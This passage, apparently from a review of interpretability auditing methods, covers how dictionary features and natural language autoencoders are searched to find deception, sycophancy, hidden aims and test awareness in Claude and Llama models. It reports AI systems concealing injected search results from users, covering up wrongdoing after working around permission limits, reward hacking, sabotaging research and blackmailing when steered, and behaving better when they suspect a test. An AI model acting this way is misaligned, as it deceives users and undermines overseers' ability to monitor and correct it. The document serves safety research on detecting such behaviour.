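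One of them, feature 30277, was active in answers where the model exploited a planted mistake. For example, the model put populations in brackets after country names, used needless decimal places, recommended films or reminded users to vote. The feature was also active on the planted documents.

In the original Llama, the same feature is active mainly on technical and scientific text, including chemistry terms, and sometimes on text about machine learning. A label based on the original model would probably mention technical subjects, so a search for "sycophancy" would probably miss the feature. Any auditor who relies on existing labels has this problem, because further training can change what a feature responds to.

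The evidence for this feature is still limited. Populations and decimal places are technical details, so some of its activity may be unrelated to the new training, though that wouldn't explain the reminders to vote. Sheshadri and colleagues could check this by running the original model on the same answers. They also knew which behaviours they were looking for when they picked the feature out of the twenty, and they do not report steering with it. They say they are unsure whether the feature would have helped an auditing team.

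The study appeared on Anthropic's blog, so it isn't an outside check. But the researchers released the model and its training data, which lets outsiders run their own audits.

*AuditBench* (2026) describes a search in which the auditor, an AI agent, calls a tool that runs 50 fixed prompts through a Llama model and keeps the 50 most active features at each token. Claude Haiku 4.5 then removes features that concern only syntax or other low-level details. It also scores how well the features active at each token fit together, and the tool discards tokens that score below 0.4.

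Filtering makes the results much easier to read, but it could remove an important feature. In *The Secret Agenda*, for example, a feature for articles and linking words made Llama confess.

### Comparing two snapshots of Claude Sonnet 4.5

In 2025, Anthropic moved from practice audits to a real one, of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, Anthropic's report on the model's abilities and safety, describes what the company believes was the first audit of a leading model's internals before release. Nobody had planted a secret aim in the model, so the researchers looked for features that had become more active during training.

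They compared two snapshots, which are copies of the model saved at different points. One came from early in post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and the other was the final model. They used one dictionary for both, trained on the middle layer, after checking that it worked about equally well on different snapshots. For each set of test texts $D$, they measured how much the average activity of feature $j$ had changed:

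$$\Delta_j(D)=\mathrm{mean}_{t\in D}\,a_{j,t}^{\text{final}}-\mathrm{mean}_{t\in D}\,a_{j,t}^{\text{early}}$$

Here $a_{j,t}$ is the feature's activity at token $t$. Four of the test sets contained invented situations that tempt the model to misbehave, for example by blackmailing someone or sabotaging research. The researchers highlighted four features that had grown on these sets:

| Feature | Label | Tokens it promotes | Places in the four top-ten lists |
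|---|---|---|---|
| 462980 | Fake or suspicious content | "fake", "fraud", "suspicious" | 1st, 1st, 3rd, 5th |
| 528235 | Machine-generated text | "lorem", from a standard placeholder text | 1st, 8th, 9th |
| 909609 | Rationalism and AI safety | "AI", "Reddit" | 2nd, 9th |
| 1016802 | Fictional content and entities | "fictional" | 7th |

Anthropic interprets this to mean that the model had become more likely to represent these situations as artificial. The labels don't mention tests or evaluations, so the researchers inferred that connection. The same lists include features for C# code, colons in data files and sexual roleplay, which is at the top of one list.

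On one of the four sets, the researchers measured activity on the prompts alone, before the model had written anything, and "fake or suspicious content" still grew more than any other feature. Sonnet 4.5 often says that it suspects a test, and the features might have been responding to those remarks, but that cannot explain the growth on this set.

No features for deception or secrecy turned up among those that changed. Anthropic finds this somewhat reassuring but says its experiments were far from conclusive. The method also detects only changes between snapshots, so even a highly active deception feature would have a $\Delta_j$ of zero if it was equally active in both.

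The features that grew on questions designed to elicit sycophancy included ones for explanations and encyclopaedic facts. This fits Anthropic's finding that the model had become less sycophantic, and suggests it may have learned to explain the facts instead of just agreeing. A search for "sycophancy" would probably have missed these features as well.

### Suppressing the signs of a test

If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, its test results may not predict how it behaves elsewhere. The researchers therefore steered Sonnet 4.5 away from the four features and six others with related labels, such as "Living in a simulation or dream" and "Lessons or tests from fate or God". They found these six by less systematic methods, such as looking at which features were active when the model said it was in a test.

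They also used four vectors made without the dictionary, from contrasting prompts such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and the same sentence with "real" in place of "fictional".

To suppress a feature, they subtracted a fixed amount of its direction at every token:

$$\mathbf{x}'=\mathbf{x}-s\,n\,\frac{\mathbf{d}_j}{|\mathbf{d}_j|}$$

Here $n$ is the average length of the activation vectors at that layer and $s$ sets the strength. If $n$ is 4 and $s$ is 0.25 in the toy dictionary, suppressing "secrecy" changes the vector from (−2, 3.5) to (−1.4, 2.7). Unlike clamping, this method subtracts the same amount whether or not the feature is active.

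The table gives results on three of the test sets. "Misaligned" means the model did what the situation tempted it to do.

| Test set | Sonnet 4.5 says it suspects a test | Misaligned, no steering | Misaligned, steered | Misaligned, older Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General temptations (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9%, depending on the vector | About 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent | Over 40% |
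| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | Not given |

On the first set, Anthropic also steered with ten random features at the same strength, and none led to a misaligned action. This control, missing from the published Claude 3 Sonnet tests, makes it much less likely that the effect came from steering strength alone. But most of the vectors raised the rate to 5% or less, and a rate of 1% is a single answer.

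Suppressing "Fake or suspicious content" also had a large effect in longer conversations with an automated auditor. In one, the unsteered model refused to train a system on user data marked "Do Not Use". The steered model used the data, though it acknowledged that this violated the policy. Anthropic found no evidence of sophisticated strategic deception, because the steered model mostly complied with harmful instructions and did not pursue aims of its own. Anthropic suggests that recognising a test may simply remind the model of its ethical principles.

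Anthropic acknowledges that steering may have damaged the model's reasoning, and that the vectors might mix awareness of tests with ideas about good behaviour. The researchers also set the steering strength by trial and error.

They then compared how active the features were during good and bad behaviour without steering, a comparison Anthropic had left for later in its work on Claude 3 Sonnet. They used 1,000 answers from the early snapshot because the final model mentioned the test in too many of its answers. Among the answers that didn't mention a test, the four features predicted which ones were misaligned better than chance, but only weakly. So without steering, these features seem to explain only a little of the model's behaviour.

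Anthropic cites a finding by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, that Sonnet 4.5 was not especially good at recognising tests when asked, compared with earlier models. Anthropic's explanation is that the model already had this ability early in post-training and that later training made it more prominent. The institute's result concerns what the model says and doesn't test the features.

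### Concealment in Claude Opus 4.5

The audit of Claude Opus 4.5, also from 2025, included a search that began with a case of deception Anthropic had noticed in an early snapshot of the model. An automated auditor let the model search the web and returned invented news reports that Anthropic had shut down its interpretability team amid a scandal. The user couldn't see these results. Claude didn't mention them and gave a cheerful summary of progress in the field, as if that was what it had found.

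The researchers ran this transcript through a dictionary of about 3 million features from the model's middle layer and looked at what was active:

- On the search results, there was a feature for prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material such as web pages to hijack a model.
- Just before the reply, there was a feature for ignoring prompt injections.
- A feature for "holding back one's true thoughts" was also active.
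- As the reply went on, a feature for "fake explanations" became active.

Anthropic infers that the model believed, in a sense correctly, that the news reports were a trick, and that it internally represented its silence about them as concealment. Anthropic attributes the behaviour to training that teaches Claude to ignore prompt injections.

Here the features were active during concealment that occurred without steering, whereas most of the deception features in *The Secret Agenda* were inactive while Gemma lied. The search method may explain the difference, since Anthropic started from the deceptive transcript and DeLeeuw and colleagues started from the feature labels. The models, dictionaries and lies also differed.

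The researchers then monitored the same features in a random sample of training transcripts and saw the pattern again in some of them. In one, Claude silently ignored an injected instruction to write in capital letters. Anthropic doesn't say how many transcripts showed the pattern or compare them with ones where Claude openly told the user about an injection. Without that comparison, the "holding back one's true thoughts" feature could be active whenever Claude ignores an injection, even when it tells the user.

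Anthropic also checked its interpretation without using features. It had the model continue the transcript with an analysis of the conversation, outside its role as the assistant. In 12 of 30 analyses, the model mentioned that the reply could count as uncooperative or deceptive. The model can therefore recognise the problem when it reads the transcript, but this doesn't establish what it represented while writing the reply.

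Another feature, which Anthropic labels "fraud/deception", shows how a deception label can mislead a monitor. It is active on descriptions of scams and promotes the words "fake", "false" and "disguise", but it was also often active when a user asked Claude to play a human character, even in a harmless roleplay.

Anthropic finds this somewhat concerning and suggests that the model has learned a connection between roleplay and deception. It also offers a more benign explanation, that the model was checking whether the roleplay was deceptive so it could refuse if necessary. The label may also be too narrow. Many texts that activate the feature describe someone assuming a false identity, so the feature may represent pretending to be someone else, for good or bad reasons. Either way, a monitor that treated the feature's activity as a sign of deception would raise many false alarms.

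### Weaker effects in Claude Opus 4.5

Anthropic also repeated the steering experiments on models' awareness of being tested. It had trained Sonnet 4.5 on situations very similar to its tests, but it left such material out of Opus 4.5's training to try to reduce this awareness.

This time, the researchers looked for features by comparing contrasting sets of transcripts instead of snapshots. In one comparison, every transcript showed a model being tested, but only some of the models were aware of the test. The researchers listed the features that best separated the two groups and picked out the notable ones by hand.

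Steering away from these features again made Opus 4.5 less likely to say it was being tested, but misaligned behaviour rose only slightly, and only in some settings. In the automated audits, random features had similar but weaker effects. On tests of sycophancy and of cooperation with deceiving a user, random features sometimes changed the scores as much as the chosen ones did, and some of the chosen ones improved the model's behaviour.

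Anthropic concludes that awareness of being tested affects Opus 4.5 less than it affected Sonnet 4.5. The random controls indicate that part of the effect came from steering itself, which is a reason to interpret the small increases cautiously. Anthropic acknowledges that it used somewhat different vectors and tests for the two models, which makes the comparison between them less secure.

In another partial outside check, the UK AI Security Institute found that an early snapshot of Opus 4.5 made fewer unprompted remarks about being in a test than Sonnet 4.5 did. Anthropic reports that these remarks had risen to about the Sonnet 4.5 level by the end of training. If the features did matter less in Opus 4.5, the model's remarks alone would not have shown it.

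### Audits in 2026

Anthropic has since added other tools but still uses dictionaries. Its February 2026 *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 lists features alongside activation oracles, which answer questions in ordinary language about a model's activations, and attribution graphs, which trace the steps leading to an output.

Anthropic was still using dictionaries in April, when its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview discussed features for "transgressive action" and two cases in which the model covered up wrongdoing. In one case the model had worked around a restriction on its permissions, and in the other it had gained access to the correct answer to a task.

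According to *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside reader's notes on the card, the dictionary came from about two-thirds of the way through the model instead of the middle. Anthropic used attribution to identify the features that mattered for an output. These features' labels include "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". Some of these labels could directly describe an AI agent's conduct, unlike most of the deception labels for Claude 3 Sonnet.

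Anthropic also used features to choose which transcripts to examine. *Section 4b*, from the same set of notes, describes an automated system that regularly sampled post-training transcripts and flagged some using features for deception, distress, awareness of being tested and reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating). This is the reverse of a prompt search, which starts with text and looks for features.

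The news site TechRadar reported that signals for manipulation and concealment didn't always show in the model's responses. Like the notes, its article repeats Anthropic's results without testing them independently.

In June 2026, Anthropic wrote in its summary of the Claude Mythos 5 audit that interpretability analyses indicate the model is aware that its reckless actions are transgressive while it takes them. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that the model's internal representations can largely distinguish tests from real use. Neither summary names the tool used, so Anthropic may have found these signals with either a dictionary or one of its newer methods.

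## Concepts that a search by words misses

Some of the most informative features in Anthropic's later audits had labels that an auditor looking for misbehaviour would be unlikely to type, such as "Fake or suspicious content". A search by words can fail at any of four points:

- The dictionary may have no feature for the concept.
- It may have a feature whose label leaves the concept out.
- The label may describe the concept in words that the query doesn't match.
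- The search may return a feature that responds to text about a behaviour but is inactive during the behaviour itself.

To succeed, a search has to get past all four, so the chances multiply:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{feature exists}) \times P(\text{label fits}) \times P(\text{query matches}) \times P(\text{feature tracks the target})$$

Each probability after the first assumes that the earlier steps went well. The numbers below are invented.

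| Step | Weapons as a topic | Lying as an act |
|---|---|---|
| The dictionary has a feature | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Its label fits | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| The query matches the label | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| The feature tracks what the searcher wants | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| All four | 0.72 | 0.056 |

Together, the steps leave the search for lying about a 0.06 chance of success, though no single step makes it hopeless. A perfect query would raise the chance to only 0.14. Perfecting the dictionary and labels as well would raise it to only 0.25, because the search could still find a feature that tracks the topic of lying, which is no use for catching lies.

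Feature splitting gives the searcher more chances. Suppose a dictionary that covers lying splits it among ten features, each with an independent chance of 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.07 of passing the remaining steps. The chance that at least one succeeds is then 0.8 × (1 − 0.93¹⁰), or about 41%. But the ten features wouldn't really be independent, because one labelling model writes all ten labels from the same kind of text. If it fails to identify the concept in one label, it will probably fail in others.

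### Features the dictionary never learned

The largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary has features for only about 60% of the London boroughs that the model can name, but that figure depends on how Templeton and colleagues counted. They checked each concept in three steps:

1. They gave the model a short phrase that named the concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and noted the five most active features at the last token.
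2. They had Claude write a label for each of the five.
3. A person judged whether any of the labels singled out the concept.

The standard was fairly strict. A label about mid-20th-century physicists "such as" Feynman didn't count, while one about those physicists and "especially" Feynman barely qualified.

A borough therefore counted as missing if its feature had a vague label or ranked sixth or lower by activity. The dictionary may have features for more than 60% of the boroughs, but a search of the labels would probably miss the others. The 60% figure combines the first two steps in the table above.

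A dictionary is also more likely to have a feature for a common concept than for a rare one. The chance is even when the concept's frequency is about one divided by the number of live features. Templeton and colleagues based this rule on 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories. When they rescaled the frequencies by the number of live features, the results for all three dictionaries fell roughly on the same S-shaped curve.

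If this rule held for a Gemma dictionary with 16,384 features, a concept mentioned about once in every 16,000 tokens would have an even chance of having its own feature. This figure is only a rough guide, because it is far outside the range tested and the test used a different model.

The rule is also hard to apply to lying. The researchers chose concepts with a single unambiguous name and counted how often that name occurred with a space on either side, but the count for "lead" the metal still included other uses of the word. Lying has no single name to count, and most lies don't contain any word for lying.

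A larger dictionary is the obvious remedy, but it would need much more training text. If an autoencoder needs a fixed number of examples to learn a concept, the amount of text must grow in proportion to the number of features. Going from 12 million live features to a billion would take about 80 times as much. Researchers can instead train on text in which the concept is common. The dictionary that helped to expose the hidden objective in Claude 3.5 Haiku was trained partly on the planted documents. Such training helps only if the text happens to include the right subject or the researchers already know what the subject is.

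Even when a concept has no feature of its own, the model may still have the concept, and the dictionary may represent it through a combination of features. Templeton and colleagues point out that a feature for large cities that aren't capitals and another for places in New York State would together specify New York City. Similarly, an AI system hiding its abilities during a test might show up as separate features for AI, exams and pretence, all active at once. A search that looks at one label at a time would miss the combination.

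### Labels that leave something out

A feature can respond to two unrelated things but get a label for only one of them. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a feature that activates on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles. If the strongest examples are all about Socrates, the labelling model will write "Socrates", and a search for Los Angeles will miss the feature.

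The usual check may miss the mistake. In the example, the feature is active on only about 0.01% of tokens, so there is about a 90% chance that it is active on none of 1,000 tokens drawn at random. Such a sample can't show that the label is incomplete, or even completely wrong. A better test would deliberately include texts on which the feature is active, from weakly to strongly.

Averaging over a whole dictionary can hide bad features as well. Zhang and Wang measure how much of the total activity on an input $x$ comes from feature $i$, which they call its dominance:

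$$\rho_i(x) = \frac{|f_i(x)|}{\sum_j |f_j(x)|}$$

$f_i(x)$ is the activity of feature $i$. Suppose that 95 of a dictionary's 100 features each have a single clear meaning, and that the other five mix several meanings but account for 30% of the activity. An unweighted average would still give the dictionary a score of 95%.

Among hundreds of dictionaries with between 4,000 and 128,000 features, the ten most frequently active features accounted for 7.8% of the activity on an input in the median dictionary, and for more than 30% in some. The most dominant features tended to be harder to interpret than the rest. They were also more redundant, meaning that several had almost the same direction. Some dictionaries that scored well on the usual measures had this problem.

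This matters more for prompt search than for label search. When researchers rank features by activity, dominant features are likely to appear near the top, so the features there may be the least readable. The finding applies less to deception features, which are probably active too rarely to be dominant. The greater risk with a rare feature is that the test sample never activates it.

Researchers can also label a feature by its effects on the output, using the tokens it promotes or what the model writes when they steer with it. This method has found features that labels based on input texts missed, such as one in Pythia that makes "her" and "she" more likely. It suits features that promote distinctive words, which a feature for lying may not do.

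### Counting the words in Anthropic's labels

In the appendix to the Claude 3 Sonnet paper, Templeton and colleagues sorted 90 relevant features under headings. The table counts how many of those features have an obvious word in their published labels.

| Word or stem | Where it should appear | Matches there | Matches in all 90 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| "weapon" | Weapons of mass destruction and catastrophic risks | 8 of 14 | 12 |
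| "deceiv", "decept", "lie" or "lying" | Deception and social manipulation | 3 of 10 | 3 |
| "sycophan" | No heading of its own | – | 0 |

One of the eight weapons labels contains the word "weapons" only as part of "bioweapons", so a search for whole words would find seven. The three deception labels contain "deceived", "deceiving" and "lying". None of the ten labels under the heading that includes "deception" contains that noun, so a search for it alone would return nothing.

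Adding "mislead" and "pretend" to the search brings the total to five. Four of the other five labels concern ulterior motives, things that seem harmless but aren't, opinions, and empathy. The fifth is "People exposing their true goals after a triggering event", the appendix's label for the feature that the main text calls "treacherous turns". The label is accurate enough, but few people looking for deception would search for "goals" or "triggering". A semantic search might do better, since the label is fairly close in meaning to "betrayal".

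Templeton and colleagues found features mainly with prompts, picked these ones by hand, and decided which heading each belonged under. The count therefore estimates how often a label they considered relevant contains an obvious word. It can't measure what share of the dictionary's deception features a keyword search would find, because nobody knows how many there are. Two of the ten labels, on opinions and empathy, hardly describe deception, and without them the result would be 3 of 8. With so few labels, the gap between 8 of 14 and 3 of 10 could also easily be chance.

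The lack of matches for "sycophan" is more useful, because the appendix does include two of the paper's three sycophancy features. One label mentions empathy and the other mentions "insincere or sarcastic praise", so a search for "praise" would find only the second.

### Asking Claude to forget a word

Better search terms wouldn't always help. In one short case study, Templeton and colleagues found a feature that was directly relevant to an untruthful answer but whose label described something else.

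Without steering, Claude 3 Sonnet claimed to have forgotten a word when asked to "forget" it. The model can't do this on request, since the word is still in the text it processes.

The researchers then looked at which features were active just before Claude's final answer. One of them, 1M/284095, represents internal conflicts and dilemmas. The texts that activate it most include one about a man "in a terrible quandary". When they clamped this feature to twice its maximum activation, Claude revealed the word and explained that it couldn't really forget things. Clamping 1M/560566, a feature that represents openness and honesty, also produced a truthful answer.

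Templeton and colleagues say they might not have predicted that a feature for dilemmas would be active here, and they give it as an example of what a dictionary can reveal when researchers aren't looking for a particular concept. The closest features in the dictionary concern trade-offs, opposing principles and legal conflict, and others nearby concern reluctance and guilt. Neither of the two features is among the 90 in the appendix, so even someone who read the whole list would have missed them.

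The honesty feature would have been easier to find, because "honesty" is the obvious opposite of "deception", though the paper doesn't describe how the researchers found it. Its success is a reason to search for good behaviour as well as bad, because a feature that is less active than usual during a lie can be as informative as one that is active.

This result still comes from only one prompt, and the researchers report no test with unrelated features at the same strength. It is also debatable whether Claude was lying. It might have had no clear representation of its own limits and given the answer that a cooperative person would give. The steered answer counts against this, because it explained the limit correctly, so the information was available to Claude.

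The case also doesn't show that the dilemma feature detects lies. The feature should be active too when a character in a novel can't decide whom to marry, and it could be inactive when a model lies without any competing tendency to tell the truth. Researchers could test this by comparing the feature's activity on false claims of having forgotten something with its activity on honest answers to the same request.

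The case does support starting the search from the behaviour. Prompt search found a relevant feature whose label nobody would have thought to search for, much as it later found "holding back one's true thoughts" in Claude Opus 4.5. Ranking the active features by attribution could shorten the list someone has to read. Both methods need an example of the bad behaviour, which an auditor may not have.

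### Features for the trappings of a behaviour

Most of the deception features in Gemma did not activate while the model lied. One explanation was that they responded to discussion of deceit rather than to lying itself. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* studies the same problem in more detail for reasoning. It tests whether features that separate reasoning from ordinary text respond to the reasoning or only to phrases that go with it, such as "wait" and "let's break this down".

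The paper gives a mathematical reason to expect a sparse autoencoder to capture stock phrases rather than reasoning. A stock phrase always adds roughly the same thing to the model's activations, while the reasoning differs from one text to the next and spreads over many directions. Suppose that "wait" adds 2 units along one direction and the line of argument adds 0.2 units along each of 100 others, all at right angles. The two contributions are equally large, because √(100 × 0.2²) = 2. A sparsity penalty of $\lambda$ lowers each coefficient by $\lambda/2$ and removes any smaller than that. With $\lambda$ = 0.5, the coefficient for "wait" falls from 2 to 1.75, and all 100 coefficients for the argument become zero.

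This toy case and the theorem behind it assume that the dictionary contains all the right directions, so the loss comes entirely from the penalty. Real dictionaries are messier, and Google's Gemma dictionaries use a learned threshold instead of this penalty. The argument might apply even more strongly to lying than to reasoning, because a false statement can be about anything, while words such as "trust" and "secret" recur in stories about liars.

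To test the idea, the researchers took the 100 features in each dictionary that best separated worked solutions from web text. They found the tokens that activated each feature most and inserted a few of them into text that contained no reasoning. They measured the increase in activity with Cohen's $d$, the difference between two averages divided by their pooled standard deviation. These are some of the results for features chosen on a set of difficult mathematics problems:

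| Model and layer | Large increase ($d$ ≥ 0.8) | Smaller increase | Little or none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, layer 22 | 23 | 22 | 55 |
| Gemma 3 4B, layer 22 | 63 | 27 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B, layer 19 | 46 | 31 | 23 |

Across all the models, layers and datasets, between 45% and 90% of the features responded to the inserted tokens. The upper figure is a little high because it includes effects as small as 0.2, and because the researchers tried several ways of inserting tokens and kept the strongest result for each feature.

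They put 248 of the remaining features through a harder test. Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, read the texts that activated a feature and guessed what pattern it followed. It then wrote two kinds of counterexample:

- text with the pattern but no reasoning, which counted if the feature reached more than half of its highest activity on the reasoning texts
- a paraphrase of real reasoning, which counted if the feature stayed below 5% of that highest activity

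Gemini had up to ten rounds for each of the 248 features and classified none as a genuine reasoning feature. Some of the features responded to phrases such as "We are given", whether or not any reasoning followed.

None of the 248 features passed, but the test is very demanding. A feature for one kind of reasoning would fail if a paraphrase changed the kind of reasoning. Gemini also both wrote the counterexamples and gave the final verdict. Running the same procedure on a feature with an uncontroversial label, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, would help show whether any feature can pass. The paper also accepts that reasoning might be spread over many features, none of which would pass alone.

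Researchers could easily adapt the procedure to test a candidate deception feature. They could insert "betrayal" and "secret" into honest answers, then rewrite real lies in plain words that never mention deceit. A feature that activated on the honest answers but not on the lies would be responding to vocabulary. This test would catch a misleading feature before anyone relied on it as a monitor, but it wouldn't find a better one.

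### Concepts without a word

Some concepts may have no word to search for. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that people and models divide up the world differently, so some of a model's concepts won't match any human one. They mention a move that surprised experts when the Go program AlphaGo played Lee Sedol in 2016. People still have no name for whatever general idea lay behind it. Researchers later extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero, a program that plays chess, and taught them to four top grandmasters, so people can understand some unfamiliar concepts of this kind.

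The more common problem may be that a model's concept nearly matches a human word. When researchers found a neuron that roughly followed whether a text was positive or negative, they named it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would prefer a new word, written something like $\text{sentiment}_M$, with the $M$ for "machine", to remind readers that the model's concept probably differs from theirs in ways that no one has yet worked out. A new word could have helped with the "fraud/deception" feature in Claude Opus 4.5, which was also often active during harmless roleplay. It would have been less likely to suggest that Claude was being deceptive.

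They also propose creating such words by adding a new word to the model's vocabulary and training only its vector, using examples of preferred answers. In their demonstrations, one new word controlled the length of the model's answers and another made the answers more varied. A third stood for answers that the model itself rates as good, and using it in prompts helped them see what those answers were like.

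The third word is the most relevant to sycophancy. If a model's idea of a good answer includes flattery, asking for answers that are good in that sense might produce flattery. But Hewitt and colleagues present the method as a proof of concept, and none of these three words concerns deception, sycophancy or weapons.

A long description may be able to replace a missing word. In conversation, that seems as awkward as having to describe a house every time instead of saying "house". This matters less for a search, because a semantic search accepts a whole sentence as a query.

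### Descriptions in place of a dictionary

A newer method avoids both the dictionary and the query. A natural language autoencoder turns a model's activations directly into a paragraph of English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built theirs at Anthropic from two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation vector $\mathbf{h}$ and writes a description $z$. The other, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to recover the vector. Training rewards the pair for making this error small:

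$$L = \mathrm{mean}\,\big|\mathbf{h} - \mathrm{AR}(z)\big|^2$$

where AR stands for the reconstructor. The researchers first train both copies on summaries of text written by Claude Opus 4.5, because otherwise the descriptions come out as nonsense. After full training, the reconstructions capture 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), labelling is the slowest stage of work with a sparse autoencoder and the stage where the work becomes less reliable. Natural language autoencoders have no separate labelling stage and no fixed list of features that might lack a concept. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues name unpredictable gaps in coverage as a weakness of sparse autoencoders.

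The method has already found problems that few people would have thought to search for. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. One prompt mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". The descriptions led them to faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers.

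The researchers also returned to the Claude model trained to exploit its scorer's mistakes. Automated auditors with a natural language autoencoder sometimes found the cause of its behavior without access to the training data, and did better than auditors using the baseline methods. The autoencoder hadn't been trained on that data either, so this was a harder test than the original exercise with a dictionary.

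The descriptions often contain false details. For a text that mentions a royal dynasty, the description may name a king who doesn't appear in it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme was usually right even when the details were wrong, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at several neighbouring tokens. The descriptions can still be used to generate ideas, but a false claim about deception would be much more serious than a false detail about a king.

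Causal tests gave mixed results. Claude was completing a rhyme, and the descriptions suggested it would end in "rabbit". The researchers edited a description to mention a mouse instead, turned both versions back into vectors, and steered Claude with the difference between them. This worked only about half the time, and some of the lines Claude wrote were odd.

A good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a good description either. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that Chalnev independently developed a similar method, whose descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. But simple linear probes were better at classifying the same activations. Chalnev took the high score mainly as a sign that the two halves of the system work together. A description might identify an activation by giving the text's subject and last few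 words, without mentioning that the statement is false.

The descriptions may be most useful for finding out what further training has done to a model. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) could identify the aim of the training before the altered model had written any tokens. The most informative activations came before the user's prompt. On emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behavior makes it misbehave more widely, the method beat a baseline that doesn't use the model's internals but did worse than the best methods for comparing models.

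Researchers with thousands of descriptions to read end up searching them by words again. To study the language switching, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues searched the descriptions for the names of languages. That works well for "Russian", but a search for "deception" would still miss a description that said the model was keeping something to itself.

A direct test would need cases in which the researchers know the answer. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses such cases: English essays by writers with one of nine native languages. The researchers give Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, either an essay or descriptions of four to eight activations from that essay, and ask it to name the writer's native language, wording the question 32 different ways. For deception, they could use pairs of answers to the same question, one true and one false, and ask a reader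 to pick out the lie from descriptions of the activations alone.
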